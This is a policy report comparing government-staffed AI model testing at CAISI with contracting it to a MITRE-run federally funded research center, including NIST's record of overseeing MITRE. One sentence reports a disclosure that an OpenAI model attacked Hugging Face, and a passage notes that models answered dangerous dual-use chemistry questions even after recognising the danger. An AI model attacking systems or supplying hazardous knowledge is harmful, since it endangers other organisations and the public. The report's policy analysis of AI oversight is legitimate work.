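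NIST describes both efforts as two-year sprints, while Abe told CyberScoop that the centers should have a large effect on their industries within three years. The 2025 orders lasted one year, and HigherGov's records show no options to extend them. NIST would have to pay for the remaining work with new orders or changes to the old ones. The drone goal is specific enough for outsiders to check later. For now, the two centers provide evidence that NIST can start AI work through MITRE quickly, but little evidence of how good that work is.

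NIST left the testing of frontier models to CAISI rather than MITRE. In its December announcement, NIST said that CAISI leads evaluations of American and adversary systems, and it cited CAISI's voluntary agreements with several developers. MITRE's centers are also supposed to develop "technology evaluations", but as part of helping industry adopt AI safely.

This record could still support a good case for giving MITRE a larger role, though neither NIST nor MITRE made that case in their announcements. NIST could use the same contract to order tests that MITRE engineers would build and run, while CAISI chose what to test, dealt with the developers and interpreted the results. Commerce would not have to create a new FFRDC, and MITRE would work under the conflict-of-interest rules that already apply to it. The arrangement would suit tests of hacking ability best, because developing AI agents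 for cyberdefense requires similar skills. Chemical and biological tests would be much harder to justify as the work of a cybersecurity center.

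## The case for testing AI with government staff

People who want the government to do the testing itself would put new money into CAISSI, let its own employees design and run the most important tests, and buy only narrow services from outside. Few of them have argued directly against a contractor-run center. Most were arguing about CAISSI's budget or legal standing, so this section has to infer part of the case against a contractor from those arguments.

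### Who wants a larger CAISSI

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the office into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire, but withdrew both because he did not yet know the right numbers.

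Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also wants CAISI to grow. He told the same committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants it to recruit talented people for limited periods in government, which he called "tours of duty". Obernolte pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

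OpenAI called in June for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, quotes analysts who thought developers might worry about security officials slowing their releases. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian office it already knows, though its praise for CAISI's testing may still be accurate.

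### Why the government would want the skill itself

The best argument for government staff is that officials may have to decide, after a test, whether to warn the president, restrict a model's export or ask a developer to wait. They need to know how far to trust the result, and people who have built and run such tests are in the best position to judge that.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press an example of how a test can mislead. A tester who asks an AI agent to book a flight and checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The tester would have to read through every step to see it. An official who receives a contractor's summary is in a similar position. The official could ask for the full records, but would need time and current experience to understand them.

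The Federation of American Scientists memo proposing CAISI+ ties testing to decisions most closely. It would make the office's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the power to issue warnings and contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing. A contractor could hardly hold that job, but an official could do it using tests that someone else ran, and the FFRDC rules already require the sponsor to have experts who can judge the work. The disagreement is over how much testing officials must do themselves to stay good judges of it. The answer is probably a fair amount, because methods for testing AI change so quickly.

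Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November 2026 that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is a fair objection to relying on small private firms but a weak one against an FFRDC, because several FFRDCs, including Los Alamos, do highly classified work.

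Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies are developing a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Gottheimer's bill would make reviews compulsory, and developers would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before releasing a model. A compulsory review that can delay a company's product is harder to delegate to a contractor than a voluntary test. But the bill would give the reviews to the National Security Agency, with Commerce writing the regulations, so supporters of government testing do not always support CAISI.

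The existing office could also start sooner, since it already has staff and agreements with developers, while NAIL's supporters expect a new FFRDC to take about 18 months. This advantage is smaller for the most sensitive tests. Some require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds a copy must protect it from foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would provide enough computing power, far fewer than developers use for training. It puts the cost of setting up CAISI+ at $155 million to $275 million, mainly because of security. A contractor without a suitable facility would face similar expense and delay.

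### CAISSI's testing record

The office signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated the terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

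Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because testers learn little about a model's knowledge from its refusal to discuss a nerve agent, and an attacker may find a way around that refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

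Five of the largest developers have agreed to let a government office test their models, though no law requires it. This is strong evidence that developers will trust such an office with their most valuable products. The number of evaluations is weaker evidence of quality, because a quick run of standard tests counts the same as a long study of an unreleased model.

Outsiders can judge the work best from the assessments of Chinese models. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release. On CAISI's tests, its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities to those of Anthropic's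 Opus 4.6, about four months older.

CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release, which is quick for a small office. But the assessment did not depend on a developer's cooperation. CAISI's public record therefore consists mostly of work that any competent laboratory could have done, and most of its work that required special access is not public.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may have reported problems privately, or the companies may have chosen not to credit it. The comparison makes CAISI look weak, but AISI is also a government office, so its success supports testing by government staff.

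### Money and people

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer put CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the UK institute has about eight times the budget, while Transformer says almost six times. The two ratios are consistent if the Associated Press left out the loan, in which case both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

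Staffing estimates are rougher, but Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many people as CAISI. It also describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI has also lost staff.

The House bill would not bring CAISI close to its British counterpart. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, less than a third of the $67 million that is the lowest operating budget in the CAISI+ memo. Obernolte's $100 million falls in the middle of the memo's range. According to Transformer, House rules kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators. Congress would also still have to appropriate the money each year.

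The case for government staff depends partly on an office that does not exist yet. NAIL does not exist yet either, and supporters of both need Congress to spend much more than it has so far. With CAISSI, Congress could increase funding gradually and see what each increase produced.

### The White House's control over the office

The most serious problem for the case for government staff is the turnover in CAISI's leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he became CAISI's director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months after taking the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the office in the meantime. In November it still had no permanent director.

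The Hindustan Times reported that in June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new executive order. They had also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements seem to have survived, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies as CAISI partners in August.

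The publishing ban may not have covered everything. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and NIST lists it on the center's page. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, since the administration has no reason to hide their weaknesses. Still, members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

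Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the center's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

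The center could use more influence. Transformer reported that CAISI apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model's export, but that the tests had little effect on the decision. Nobody in the government or the companies had to act on the results.

If an FFRDC did the testing, the White House could not dismiss its staff as it dismissed Burns, because they would work for a contractor. A nonprofit with other sponsors might find it easier to resist pressure. But an FFRDC's sponsor decides what work to order and may control what the operator can publish. If NIST were told to stay quiet, it could probably keep MITRE quiet too, unless the sponsoring agreement gave MITRE a right to publish. A contractor's findings would also be no more binding on developers than CAISSI's are.

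### What CAISSI buys from outside

CAISI already relies on outsiders for some of its work. Hansen reported in MeriTalk on a notice from early 2026 in which NIST looked for companies to host and run open-weight models for CAISI. NIST wanted companies that could get a newly released model running quickly, check that it worked correctly and handle sudden increases in use. It also specified that they should not keep the data from the tests, presumably because test questions are of little use once leaked and some concern weapons. NIST expected to ask for quotations by the end of March and perhaps choose a company by the end of June.

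Supporters of a government office have this kind of narrow service in mind. The company supplies the computers, and CAISI's staff decide what to ask the model and how to interpret its answers. The small agreement with Signature Science for chemical and biological benchmarks gives a company a larger role, because Signature Science writes the test.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and other infrastructure for AI, signed a cooperative research agreement with the office in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem with 600 questions on subjects that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even when they recognized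 that a question could be dangerous.

Government officials chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, said the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions, but Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. If so, CAISI could expand its testing through more such agreements, without an FFRDC. But Scale's staff helped design the test, ran the models and announced the results. If CAISI did most of its testing this way, it would lose much of the hands-on experience that is the main reason for keeping the work in government.

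CAISI's other outside help is less like contracting. CAISI agreed with OpenMined to develop methods for testing AI systems while keeping data confidential, and with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to work on evaluating AI systems. NIST has also invited AI experts to join CAISI as federal employees or guest researchers.

NIST has not named MITRE or the cybersecurity center among its partners for CAISI's model testing. MITRE could have helped less formally, for example through the NIST AI consortium, which had grown to about 280 member organizations when NIST renamed it in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. Any such help was probably minor, because NIST would have had little reason to leave MITRE out of its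 announcements.

### Private evaluators

A third option is to leave most of the testing to private evaluators and auditors hired by the developers. The White House accord of September 2026 takes this approach. That month Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Relying on private evaluators could bring in more testers quickly at little public cost. But developers can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on the companies' own tests or on testers they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

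The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would give that kind of supervision to the government. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI's staff would need to know enough about testing to tell a good auditor from a bad one, so the plan would not much reduce the expertise the government needs. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill by July 2026, and the publication Transformer gave it almost no chance in the current Congress.

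## How NIST directs MITRE's work

Critics of a contractor-run AI center worry that officials would lose control of the testing, or lose the skill to judge it. NIST has directed MITRE's work in cybersecurity, a related field, for 12 years, so its record is the closest evidence available. The contract terms and prices are public. Much less is public about daily practice, and almost nothing is public about how well NIST has overseen the work.

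### The sponsoring agreement and the master contract

NIST directs MITRE through the sponsoring agreement and a contract for the work. Under the rules in force in 2014, an agency could write the sponsoring agreement into the contract or sign it separately. NIST does not appear to have published its agreement in either form, so outsiders cannot check whether MITRE may publish a finding that NIST would rather not make public, or who would keep the equipment if NIST changed operators. Both terms would be important for an AI center.

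NIST's contract with MITRE is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which sets general terms and a ceiling and lets the agency buy work one order at a time. Only MITRE can receive orders under it. The ceiling is $5 billion over 25 years, in five-year steps. Washington Technology's *MITRE to support NIST with cybersecurity FFRDC* (2014) reported a contract of $5 million, which is a thousandth of the ceiling and less than any of the three orders NIST placed when it awarded the contract.

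The ceiling is a poor guide to how much work NIST planned, because an IDIQ contract commits the agency to buy only a minimum, usually a small one. By March 2025, more than ten years in, NIST and other agencies had used about 5% of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's contract record, *DOCSB134114CQ0010*. AFCEA's *Agency Seeking Advanced Input* reported that NIST's earlier draft had a ceiling of $400 million for the first five years. Five such periods come to $2 billion, the total NIST planned before it raised the ceiling, so NIST probably just multiplied a rough five-year figure by five.

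NIST has extended MITRE's contract twice, to September 2029, and two more options would extend it to 2039. Because the options let NIST keep MITRE without inviting other bids, it has held only one competition for the contract, in 2014, when three organizations bid. Other organizations can bid again only if NIST lets an option lapse, and they would then be competing with MITRE after it had run the center for at least 15 years.

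### One order from start to finish

The order for operations management and facilities planning ran for all of the first five years, so it shows most stages of NIST's process.

NIST began by defining the work. At the industry day in January 2014, Tim McBride, a program manager at the NCCoE, went through the statements of work for the master contract and for the first three orders NIST planned to place, according to SAM Daily (2014). A statement of work lists the tasks the contractor must do and the products it must deliver, so whoever writes it has a large influence on what gets done.

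The next step is to check that the order falls within the master contract. This was a formality for the first three orders because NIST wrote them together with the contract. The check matters more for later orders, where the agency that wants the work also decides whether the contract covers it.

NIST asked for proposals in April 2014. In May it showed bidders around the NCCoE's existing lab and the larger building that would become its second phase. It told them that the operator would manage the lab but other parties would do all the renovation and fitting out. NIST then chose MITRE and placed the order, worth up to $17.6 million.

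Organizations therefore competed for the first three orders along with the master contract. For later orders, NIST sends a request only to MITRE and negotiates the price. Contract databases can be misleading about this. For example, HigherGov marks even MITRE's 2025 orders as "full and open competition", apparently because NIST held a competition for the master contract, but it lists the number of bidders as "not applicable".

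HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-DOC14467* shows that the operations order was priced at cost plus a fixed fee. NIST pays MITRE's allowable costs plus a fee agreed on at the start. Because the fee does not grow if the work costs more than expected, MITRE earns nothing extra by overspending, but it has little financial reason to economize. NIST bears most of the risk that the work will cost more than estimated.

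Agencies normally use this kind of pricing when costs are hard to predict, as in research, but that reason is weaker for maintaining a building. NIST's draft contract would also have allowed fixed-price orders, under which MITRE would have absorbed any overrun. However, every order with a price type listed in HigherGov's records, including those from 2025, is cost plus fixed fee.

MITRE worked on the order from 20 September 2014 to 29 September 2019. The order's value grew to $18.6 million, only about 6% above the original ceiling. The yearly bills are harder to interpret because the average cost of an hour rose from $277 in 2016 to $343 in 2017, then fell to $142 in 2019. MITRE billed $4.5 million for about 16,200 hours in 2016, $3.4 million for 9,900 hours in 2017 and $3.6 million for 25,600 hours in 2019.

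Salaries do not change like that, so the bills almost certainly included other costs, such as building services, in proportions that varied from year to year. A NIST official would have needed the detailed invoices and some knowledge of what it costs to run a lab to tell whether each bill was fair. The hours amount to about 8 full-time staff in 2016, 5 in 2017 and 12 in 2019, so most of the 40 people MITRE had expected to employ would have been working on other orders.

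The last stage is acceptance, when an official confirms that MITRE has done what the order required. The official can inspect a demonstration system or a draft guide and send it back. Running a building produces nothing comparable to inspect, so the official can mostly check only that MITRE did the work and that its costs were allowable. NIST committed the full $18.6 million, but the public data do not show whether it ever refused a bill or asked MITRE to redo something.

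MITRE still had the facilities work ten years after the award. Govly's *Support Services Contract for NCCOE Facilities Management Awarded to MITRE* records an order that began in September 2024, worth $3.4 million for a year with a ceiling of $5.2 million. The first order had averaged $3.7 million a year, though it also covered operations management. Other companies could easily do this work, so NIST's decision to leave it with MITRE suggests that NIST has valued the convenience of a single operator over the possible savings from competition.

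### Orders from other agencies

Other agencies can also buy MITRE's work through NIST, under a program called Work for Others. NCCoE's *Strengthening Public Sector Cybersecurity*, a brochure for possible customers, sets out the procedure:

1. The agency contacts the NCCoE's program office and fills in a form describing what it needs.
2. The program office and NIST's contracting office check that the request fits the master contract, suits the mission of the NCCoE and the FFRDC, and is feasible. If they reject it, the agency may revise it and try again.
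3. If they approve, NIST helps the agency prepare an interagency agreement, under which one federal agency pays another. The paperwork can include a statement of work, an independent government estimate of the cost and a report on market research.
4. NIST's contracting office sends MITRE a request for proposals and negotiates with it. The agency reviews MITRE's proposal.
5. NIST's contracting office places the order with MITRE.

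MITRE therefore cannot sign up customers on its own under this contract. Officials can compare MITRE's price with the cost estimate, and the market research is the one step at which someone should ask whether another supplier could do the job. NIST does not routinely publish the estimates or the research. It also does not seem to publish the number of requests it rejects, which would be the simplest measure of how strictly it applies its three criteria.

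NIST has apparently opened the program to more customers since January 2014, when it answered its critics by limiting outside use to federal agencies. The brochure now also invites state and city governments and nonprofits. The procedure was clearly designed for federal agencies, since the agreement and its forms are for payments between them, and it is not obvious how a city would place an order. Every outside customer in the orders described below is a federal agency.

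One of them is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks. In September 2025 NIST placed an order on CISA's behalf to support Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog of known software flaws that security teams worldwide rely on. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770134* (2025) lists the order at $8.2 million for one year.

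The choice of contract is odd, because Homeland Security has its own MITRE-run FFRDC. HigherGov's *70RSAT20D00000001-70RCSJ24FR0000018* lists an earlier order for work on the catalog under Homeland Security's contract with MITRE. The two records do not show whether the NIST order replaced that one or added to it. Either way, CISA could choose between two sponsors' contracts with MITRE. If customers can do that, a strict scope review at NIST would only send some of them to another sponsor's contract.

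A smaller order, for the Space Force's Space Systems Command, was worth up to $1.9 million over the same year. The Air Force, which paid for it, had committed about $202,000, roughly 10%, when the order was placed, and HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770131* (2025) lists the rest as still to come. Paying in installments makes it easy for a customer to stop work that is going badly. NIST's two AI orders from the same autumn were fully funded from the start.

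| Order to MITRE under the NIST contract | Who paid | Period | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry use cases | NIST | 2014–2016 | $6.1 million |
| Building blocks | NIST | 2014–2016 | $5.5 million |
| Operations and facilities planning | NIST | 2014–2019 | $18.6 million |
| Facilities management | NIST | 2024–2025 | $5.2 million |
| CVE support | CISA | 2025–2026 | $8.2 million |
| Space Systems Command support | Air Force | 2025–2026 | $1.9 million |
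| AI for manufacturing | NIST | 2025–2026 | $9.9 million |
| AI for critical infrastructure | NIST | 2025–2026 | $9.9 million |

The table lists only selected orders, so it does not show how the contract divides between NIST and outside customers. HigherGov's data on budget accounts give a rough idea. By March 2025, about 19% of the money it could trace to an account had come from NIST's working capital fund, which handles payments from other agencies. The share of outside work could be higher, since agencies can also pay from their own accounts, as CISA seems to have done. It could also be lower, since NIST uses the fund for some of its own costs. The Professional Services Council warned in 2013 that the center would become an open-ended organization. The HigherGov data show that the center serves more than NIST, but not that outside customers dominate it.

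HigherGov also estimates staffing for the 2025 orders at 43 full-time workers for the CVE catalog, 10 for the Space Force and 52 for each AI center. Each estimate works out to about $190,000 per person, so HigherGov probably calculated them from the price, and they are not evidence of how many people MITRE assigned.

NIST also buys work from MITRE outside the cybersecurity center. In February 2026 it ordered up to $1.8 million of applied research from MITRE over two years, for a project it labeled "AIFAD", under a different Commerce contract (HigherGov's *1331L523D13OS0003-1333ND26FNB670030* (2026)). NIST held no competition for the order because, it said, only MITRE could do the work. The contract may belong to the Treasury's FFRDC, which Commerce co-sponsors, since the order's title includes the word "FFRDC". Commerce could plausibly buy AI testing from MITRE by that route too, and a review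 of the cybersecurity center alone would miss some of MITRE's work for NIST.

### Who does what in Rockville

Four groups of people work on the NCCoE's projects, and they have different employers.

NIST employees run the NCCoE as a whole, as NIST promised when it announced the award, and set the agenda for MITRE's technical work. A NIST employee usually leads a project, agrees on its goals with the industry concerned, and decides which problem to work on next.

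MITRE employees do much of the engineering. They design and build the demonstration systems, write up the results with NIST's staff and keep the lab running. MITRE's promotional publication *Securing Systems for an Interconnected World* (2025) describes a more active role, with MITRE's teams "scanning the continually shifting digital landscape for emerging, unexpected problems" and developing guidance with funding from NIST. MITRE could find problems in this way while NIST decides which ones to work on. That would still give MITRE some influence over the agenda, even if a NIST official approves every project.

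According to the University System of Maryland's *USM, MITRE Partner to Operate New Cybersecurity R&D Center* (2014), the system's campuses at College Park and Baltimore County would be MITRE's partners, helping with research, engineering, operations and facilities planning. NIST's contract is with MITRE, so university staff would answer to NIST through MITRE, presumably as subcontractors.

The NCCoE's model cooperative research agreement (CRADA) for technology companies has only two parties, NIST and the company. A company's engineers may work with MITRE's staff every day, but NIST decides which companies join and on what terms. NIST also states in the agreement that it does not evaluate the company's products under it.

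NIST publishes the center's practice guides under its own name. NIST and MITRE employees are usually listed together as authors, sometimes with people from the companies, and readers cannot tell who wrote which part. NIST decides whether to publish a guide, so it is responsible for any errors, even those made by a MITRE engineer.

### What a NIST employee may tell a MITRE employee to do

A NIST project lead cannot manage a MITRE engineer like a NIST employee. Federal purchasing rules generally bar personal-services contracts, in which officials supervise a contractor's workers more or less continuously, as they would government employees. Without that rule, agencies could use contracts to get around civil service hiring laws.

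The lead can tell MITRE what result NIST wants. For example, the lead could ask for a working system that protects patient records on hospital tablets, with certain security features, by a certain month. The lead can reject the system if it falls short. But the lead should leave hiring, engineers' hours, time off and performance reviews to MITRE's managers.

The contracting officer, who signs the orders, appoints a contracting officer's representative in writing to follow the technical work and handle much of the contact with MITRE. The representative answers MITRE's questions, reads its progress reports, checks its invoices against the work done and recommends whether to accept the result, but cannot change the price, schedule or scope. If the project lead decides that the hospital system should also cover laptops, and the statement of work does not allow for that, the contracting officer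 has to change the order, and MITRE may be entitled to more money.

Federal law also reserves some decisions, such as setting policy, awarding contracts and directing federal employees, for officials. A MITRE engineer can recommend a project or draft a guide, but a NIST official has to make the decision.

These limits are hard to keep in a shared lab. The purchasing rules list signs that a contract may have turned into personal services, including work at the government's site, with the government's equipment, on tasks that civil servants also perform, for longer than a year. MITRE's engineers at the NCCoE probably meet all of these descriptions. The contract can still be legal, because the most important factor is how closely officials supervise individual workers, but NIST has to rely on its project leads' habits to comply with the rule. A careful lead will give fewer instructions than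 a manager would, and will therefore know less about how the engineers reached their results.

### Audits and reviews of NIST's oversight

There is no known public audit of how NIST oversees MITRE at the cybersecurity center. The Commerce Department inspector general's list of its reports on NIST, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, did not appear to include anything on MITRE or the center in copies from December 2020 and July 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, does not appear to have reported on the center either.

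Some of the inspector general's other reports deal with similar risks. Auditors told Commerce in 2020 to improve how it closes out contract files, and they examined the department's working capital funds in 2022. The most relevant report is *NIST Must Improve Monitoring of MEP to Prevent Waste of Financial Resources*, from 2023. MEP, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, is a NIST program that pays outside organizations to advise small manufacturers. Weak monitoring of those organizations is a reason to ask how well NIST monitors MITRE, but MEP involves many separate centers, and NIST may well monitor one operator in its own building more closely.

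The review that the rules require before each renewal should be the most useful document. NIST must have carried one out before the 2024 renewal, and probably another in 2019. It does not seem to have published either, and the rules do not require it to. The public account comes from MITRE. Yosry Barsoum, a vice president there, said in the company's announcement that the "successful comprehensive review process" had reaffirmed that MITRE was the right partner. MITRE gave no findings. The renewal is some evidence that NIST was satisfied, but nobody outside the government can tell how seriously it considered the alternatives.

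In 2026 the inspector general examined the National Vulnerability Database, another NIST cybersecurity program that has relied on a contractor. The database takes reports of software flaws and adds details such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects. An outside contractor did much of that work until its contract lapsed in February 2024. CyberScoop linked the backlog that followed to the lapse. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* reported that the backlog grew from 13,000 unprocessed flaws that month to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The inspector general blamed poor planning and management.

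The database is a separate program, and it is more vulnerable to interruption because reports arrive constantly, while the NCCoE's demonstrations can wait a few months. Still, NIST lost a contractor it relied on for a routine task and had not recovered almost two years later. A sudden break with MITRE could do similar damage at the NCCoE.

### Does NIST steer MITRE or depend on it?

The contract gives NIST strong formal control. NIST sets the agenda, approves every order under the contract, including those for other agencies, signs the agreements with companies and publishes the results. Most of the recent orders run for one year, so NIST can drop a line of work without ending its relationship with MITRE. Its contracting office also has long experience with the contract. HigherGov's records list Keith Bubar, the contract specialist who presented the draft request for proposals to bidders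 in 2014, as the approver of the CVE order and both AI orders in 2025.

But NIST also planned from the start to rely on its operator for knowledge. In its second notice of 2013, NIST wanted the operator to "develop and maintain in-depth institutional knowledge of NCCoE programs and operations", and to work with NIST on designing the mission's goals as well as pursuing them. This makes sense if the relationship will last for decades, but it also means that MITRE becomes more valuable to NIST each year and that a new operator would have to learn a great deal from it. Donna Dodson's account, in which NIST provided the direction and MITRE the personnel, is consistent with this.

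NIST's control of the building partly protects it if it needs to change operators. MITRE took over a lab that others had fitted out, so a new operator could in principle move into the same rooms. The companies' agreements would continue because they are with NIST. The staff would be harder to replace. A new operator could try to hire MITRE's engineers, as often happens when a federal service contract changes hands, but MITRE could move them to its five other FFRDCs.

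The evidence is consistent with NIST steering the work but depending on MITRE to carry it out. NIST can probably stop MITRE from doing work that NIST does not want. It is less clear that NIST could get the same work done without MITRE, or that NIST staff always know enough to challenge MITRE's technical judgment and prices. For an AI center, such a gap in knowledge would be more serious, because the center would exist to tell officials things they could not easily check.

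NIST has, or should have, records that would settle whether it directs MITRE's work in practice. The most useful would be the 2019 and 2024 reviews, including any discussion of alternatives to MITRE, and a count of federal and MITRE staff on each project. MITRE's first price for each order, compared with the final price, would also help, as would the first drafts of the statements of work. If NIST's own engineers wrote those drafts and regularly sent proposals back, then NIST is in charge in practice as well as in law. If MITRE supplied the ideas and most of the text, and NIST mostly changed the wording, then NIST sets the agenda in a much weaker sense. The government does not publish its ratings of contractors' performance, but a member of Congress could ask for most of the other records, and outsiders could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

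## What the cybersecurity center has delivered

By the end of September 2025, MITRE had spent about $237 million running the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. The NCCoE has finished dozens of guides and other products, but neither NIST nor MITRE has published much evidence that this work made companies or agencies more secure.

### Spending

The National Science Foundation asks every FFRDC each year how much it spent on research and development, and its statistics office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), publishes the results. NCSES's *Total R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers, by FFRDC* lists the center as the "National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence". The figures almost certainly cover only the FFRDC and not the whole NIST program, because they begin in fiscal year 2015, the first full year of MITRE's contract, while the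 NCCoE opened in 2012.

| Fiscal year | Spending (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 7.8 |
| 2016 | 13.1 |
| 2017 | 13.4 |
| 2018 | 19.6 |
| 2019 | 22.2 |
| 2020 | 23.6 |
| 2021 | 33.7 |
| 2022 | 28.0 |
| 2023 | 23.0 |
| 2024 | 23.6 |
| 2025 | 29.6 |

The average is about $22 million a year. Only two of the FFRDCs with a figure for 2025 spent less. Spending grew quickly until 2021, fell by about a third over the next two years and has partly recovered. The table does not adjust for inflation, and a dollar bought less in 2024 than in 2020.

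The figures for 2020 and 2024 are identical to the nearest thousand dollars, so one of them may be a copying error. An error of a few million dollars would hardly change the total, which also fits the contract data. The survey shows $208 million spent by September 2024, and HigherGov showed about $230 million committed under the contract by March 2025.

A second set of government figures makes the center look much larger. In NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and experimental development*, agencies reported committing $106.9 million to the center in 2024, including $83.6 million from the Defense Department. In NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, the center itself reported $23.6 million in federal money that year and nothing from Defense.

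The center's own figure is much more plausible. A commitment of $83.6 million would be more than a third of everything HigherGov recorded under the contract in its first ten years, and spending did not jump in 2025 as it would have with that much money. MITRE also runs a much larger FFRDC for the Defense Department, so someone may have recorded that center's money under the wrong name. The foundation knows its two surveys can disagree, and NCSES staff wrote a memo on the problem in 2014. An estimate of a similar AI center's cost based on the agencies' figure would be more than four times too high.

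NIST's two AI orders from the autumn of 2025 began too late to explain the increase that year. They should appear in the 2026 figure, which could be the highest yet.

### Staff

The NCCoE belongs to NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division, which also manages NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its cybersecurity education program. The best independent account of the division is the National Academies' *Applied Cybersecurity Division* (2025), a review by a panel of volunteer experts. The division had a budget of $62 million in fiscal 2024. MITRE's spending that year equaled 38% of that budget, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same money.

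In fiscal 2023 the division had 44 scientists, 2 support staff and 184 "associates", who work with NIST but are not its employees. The number of associates rose sharply in 2016, peaked in 2022 and then fell, roughly in line with MITRE's spending. MITRE probably employed many of them but not all. Its $23 million for 2023 would be $125,000 per associate, too little to cover an engineer's salary and overhead near Washington.

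NIST's Computer Security Division, which writes many of the agency's technical security standards, had 95 federal employees and 65 contractors and guest researchers in February 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Federal employees were therefore about 60% of that division, compared with 20% of the Applied Cybersecurity Division. NIST can do cybersecurity work with mostly federal staff, but it has chosen not to do the NCCoE's work that way.

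The spending figures also leave out the products and engineers that companies lend to the projects at their own expense. Neither NIST nor MITRE seems to have estimated what these contributions are worth.

### Output

In a draft brochure for possible partners, NCCoE (2026) claimed 22 active projects, more than 180 formal collaborators, more than 250 cybersecurity publications and more than 700 products demonstrated. All four numbers need some interpretation:

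- The 22 projects include 2 that the NCCoE was still planning and 6 that it was finishing, so 14 were fully under way.
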